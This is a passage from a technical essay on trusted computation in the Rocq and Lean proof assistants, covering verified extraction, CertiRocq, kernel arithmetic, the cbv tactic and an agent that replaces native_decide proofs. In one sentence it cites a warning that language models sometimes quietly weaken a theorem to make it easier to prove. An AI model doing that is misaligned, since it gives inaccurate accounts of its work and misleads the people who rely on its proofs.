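The correctness proof makes two large assumptions. The first is that reducing a well-typed expression always ends. Rocq cannot prove this about its own full logic, because doing so would prove that logic consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The second is that the guard checker, which MetaRocq treats as a black box, has certain properties. The team was working on a real version of the checker in September 2025. The proof therefore does not rule out errors in Rocq's guard checker, such as the two that the developers fixed in March 2026.

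The checker does not speed anything up. MetaRocq's verified extraction is closer to native evaluation. It removes the types and proofs from a Rocq program and translates the rest, in about ten steps, into Malfunction, a low-level language that OCaml's compiler can process. *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* explains that the correctness proof uses a specification of Malfunction because OCaml has no formal specification.

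According to *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, the compiled program is guaranteed to give the same value as Rocq if it has no unknowns or axioms and returns simple data, such as a truth value. This covers `evenb 1000000` and most other computations in proofs by reflection. But the guarantee ends at the Malfunction code, which the unverified OCaml compiler then compiles. Rocq (2026) lists version 1.0.0 of the extraction package, for Rocq 9.1, dated 13 March. The package produces programs to run outside Rocq, while `native_compute` still uses its own unverified translation.

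CertiRocq, a compiler for Rocq programs, can also avoid OCaml. It produces either WebAssembly or a subset of C that CompCert can compile, so in principle a chain of proofs could extend from a Rocq function to assembly code. Its developers have verified large parts of the compiler and are still working on others. They have used it to compile MetaRocq's checker.

*CertiCoq-Wasm*, which presents a verified translation to WebAssembly, reports that verification work on machine integers also uncovered a corner case that made Rocq unsound. This may be the shift error in `addmuldiv` that Martin Karup Jensen reported.

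### The cost of a compiler proof

In May 2025 Niels Voss guessed in *Trusting native_decide* that verifying Lean's compiler might take tens of millions of dollars' worth of labour and would be harder than CompCert. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. But CompCert's developers, unlike Lean's, planned for a proof from the start.

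Language models may have greatly reduced the work needed to write such proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to verify the step of the CertiRocq compiler that names every intermediate result in a program. The model wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou gave it hints in ordinary language when it got stuck but wrote none of the proof. Human experts had taken several months to write the 5,300-line proof of a closely related step.

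The model had that earlier proof as a template, so this was far easier than starting from scratch. It is still relevant to Lean, because Henrik Böving's main objection to verifying the compiler was the work of repairing the proof after every change. The compiler does change a lot. Lean replaced it in August 2025, and the release notes for version 4.30.0 of 26 May (Lean 2026) describe the final step in moving code generation to a new internal format. Much of a proof finished in early 2025 would now be about code that Lean no longer uses.

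Adapting an existing proof to changed code is close to what the model did for CertiRocq. It later extended the same proof to a richer source language, although *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports some frustration in doing so. Böving's objection therefore seems weaker now than when he made it in December 2025, but Lean does not yet have a compiler proof to adapt.

Carneiro identified a more basic obstacle in the discussion with Voss. When a user writes a recursive function, Lean gives the kernel an expression that uses a basic recursion principle and gives the compiler a version with ordinary recursive calls. Lean saves both but not the form they came from, so anyone who wanted to verify a saved library would have to show that two quite different expressions agree. Candle avoids this problem because the equations its interpreter runs are themselves theorems about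 the function.

Carneiro was asked whether one could at least verify pure functions, without input or output. He said there were no obvious counterexamples beyond those already mentioned, but that this was very different from having a plan. Five months later, Irving found the error in 0 − x, which involves only pure functions.

*Peregrine* is a code generator shared by several proof assistants. It translates Lean and Agda programs into the intermediate language that MetaRocq uses after removing types and proofs, so Lean could benefit from Rocq's verified work. Peregrine might be a starting point for the separate trusted evaluator that Böving preferred, but a Lean proof that relied on it would also depend on the translation from Lean being correct.

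### Arithmetic inside Lean's kernel

For arithmetic on natural numbers, Lean already avoids much of the extra trust that compiled code requires. Its kernel sends this arithmetic to GMP, a library for large integers. When both numbers in an addition are known, as in 3 + 4, the kernel calls GMP to compute the sum and continues with 7.

Under the logical definition, adding a million to a number takes a million steps, and multiplying a million by a million produces a chain of a trillion successors. GMP does either calculation almost instantly. Rute asked what would happen if he copied the definition of natural numbers under a new name, and Carneiro answered that arithmetic on the copy would be extremely slow, because the kernel would no longer recognize the numbers and would have to count in successors.

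Users have to trust GMP and the kernel code that decides when to call it. Unlike native evaluation, this approach uses a fixed list of operations with a clear mathematical meaning, and an independent checker can implement the same list. The kernel treats the result as ordinary conversion, so no axiom appears in the report.

The list keeps growing, however. Carneiro said in May 2025 that the additions had caused "not one but two soundness bugs", though he didn't say which ones. He gives a similar account in the opening of his Lean4Lean paper, which Broekhoff (2025) reproduces in *Don’t trust, verify*. He writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history, but that the Lean 4 kernel gained large-number arithmetic and other features for speed, and some soundness bugs came with them.

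A theorem like Candle's for addition would remove most of this risk, but Lean's C++ kernel has no such theorem. Built-in arithmetic also speeds up only arithmetic, while a program that checks a SAT solver's certificate spends much of its time on clauses and hash tables. Rocq's kernel also has built-in arrays and floating-point numbers, which introduced several more errors.

### A faster kernel, with Lean4Lean as a test bed

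The kernel's ordinary reduction could also be faster. Carneiro said that its algorithm was "not really optimized at all", and Rute proposed borrowing improvements from other systems. Both knew that changing the kernel is risky. Rute suggested making the change first in Lean4Lean, which is written in Lean, so that the change could be proved correct in Lean. According to Carneiro's paper, one purpose of the project is to justify future kernel changes.

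This depends on a finished proof that Lean4Lean is sound. In January 2025 Broekhoff listed formalizing Lean's logic and proving the kernel sound as stages still to come. By the summer of 2026, nested inductive types, the source of the Collatz error, were among the last parts missing.

Even a complete proof would guarantee less than MetaRocq's does. Carneiro showed in 2019 that no program can always decide whether two expressions are equal under Lean's rules. The kernel's test can also accept that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to accept that A equals C. A proof can therefore guarantee that every equality the kernel accepts is correct, but not that the kernel will accept every correct equality. Missing a correct equality doesn't affect soundness, but a faster kernel could reject some proofs that the old one accepted, just because it tries the steps in a different order.

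### Tactics that compute and leave a proof

Lean's developers have made more progress outside the kernel. In the 2025 discussion, Rute and Carneiro wanted a tactic that would handle common computations and construct an ordinary proof of the result. In February 2026 Wojciech Różowski announced a tactic close to this, called `cbv` for "call by value" (Różowski (2026), in *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly*).

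This example is based on one of Różowski's:

```
def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | k + 2 => fib (k + 1) + fib k

example : fib 200 % 3 = 0 := by cbv
```

`rfl`, which relies on conversion, fails here, but `cbv` succeeds. According to Lean's *Cbv Evaluator* documentation, `cbv` uses Lean's simplifier to work on one side of an equation and then the other, and stores repeated parts of an expression only once. This sharing probably makes the proof possible. The 200th Fibonacci number has 42 digits, and a program that followed the definition literally would need more than 10⁴¹ calls. Compiled code follows it literally, so `native_decide` should never finish this proof.

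For most computations, compiled code will be faster than `cbv`, because `cbv` has to construct a proof of its result and the kernel has to check that proof. Różowski gave no timings. Isabelle's `code_simp` also evaluates programs with a simplifier, and it took 132 seconds to list the primes that Candle found in 9 milliseconds. `cbv` and `code_simp` may well differ a lot in speed, but `cbv` is unlikely to replace native evaluation for large jobs.

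Lean's `cbv` tactic adds no axiom and doesn't use the compiler, so a proof that uses it has the same trusted base as any ordinary Lean proof. The tactic can also evaluate functions whose recursion relies on a termination proof, and `decide` often gets stuck on those functions.

A related tactic, `decide_cbv`, settles statements that have a decision program. One user had found that `decide` got stuck during evaluation when trying to prove that 15 is not a prime power. `decide_cbv` proved this, and also proved that 111,111,111,111,111,155 is not a prime power.

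`cbv` was part of Lean version 4.29.0 in March, and according to the release notes for version 4.30.0, it is no longer experimental. By then users could limit the number of steps, apply the tactic to assumptions as well as goals, and add their own procedures for evaluating particular functions. The tactic could also skip the second half of an "or" when the first half was true, which saves time if the second half is slow to evaluate.

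`cbv` and `decide_cbv` seem close to the automation Kim Morrison had hoped for, but older Lean code doesn't include them, so a model trained on it would need new examples.

### Replacing native proofs afterwards

ReplaceNativeDecide, an agent that GasStationManager published in December 2025, tries to replace existing native proofs with explicit proofs of the same goals. It runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each call handles one use of `native_decide` in a file, and the user can call it again until none are left. If simpler methods fail, its instructions are to trace the computation, which means working out by hand what the program would do and proving each step.

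The result is an ordinary Lean proof, so the user doesn't have to trust the agent, the compiler or the original prover. Someone should still check that the statement is unchanged, since *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. GasStationManager suggested keeping both versions, the native one for brevity and speed and the other for security.

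The agent succeeded on a small and easy sample of solutions by Aristotle and Kimina Prover. Most of the computations in them were base cases that a person could have checked.

A failed attempt would be hard to interpret, because the statement might be false, the agent might not be good enough, or the computation might be too long to write out. In some cases no replacement can exist, for example when the result depends on what a partial function returns.

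Lean 4.29 introduced separate axioms, which should make the agent's job easier because the axiom report now shows exactly which statements still need a proof, including any in imported lemmas.

Mirek Olšák thought it would be hard to follow a native computation with logical steps if `decide` had failed, because compiled code often uses a different implementation. Böving replied that the main reason to use `native_decide` is speed, since it can run exactly the same code several orders of magnitude faster, and that the difficulty is the number of steps.

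A better agent wouldn't help with SAT certificates of hundreds of megabytes, because a simple program could already translate one into an explicit Lean proof, but the kernel would struggle to process it. `cbv` has the same limitation, since it also produces a proof that the kernel must check. An evaluator that had been proved correct, as Candle's has, could avoid this because it keeps no record of its steps, but Lean doesn't have one. `bv_decide` still checks these certificates with compiled code, which has used much less memory since version 4.29.0, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026).
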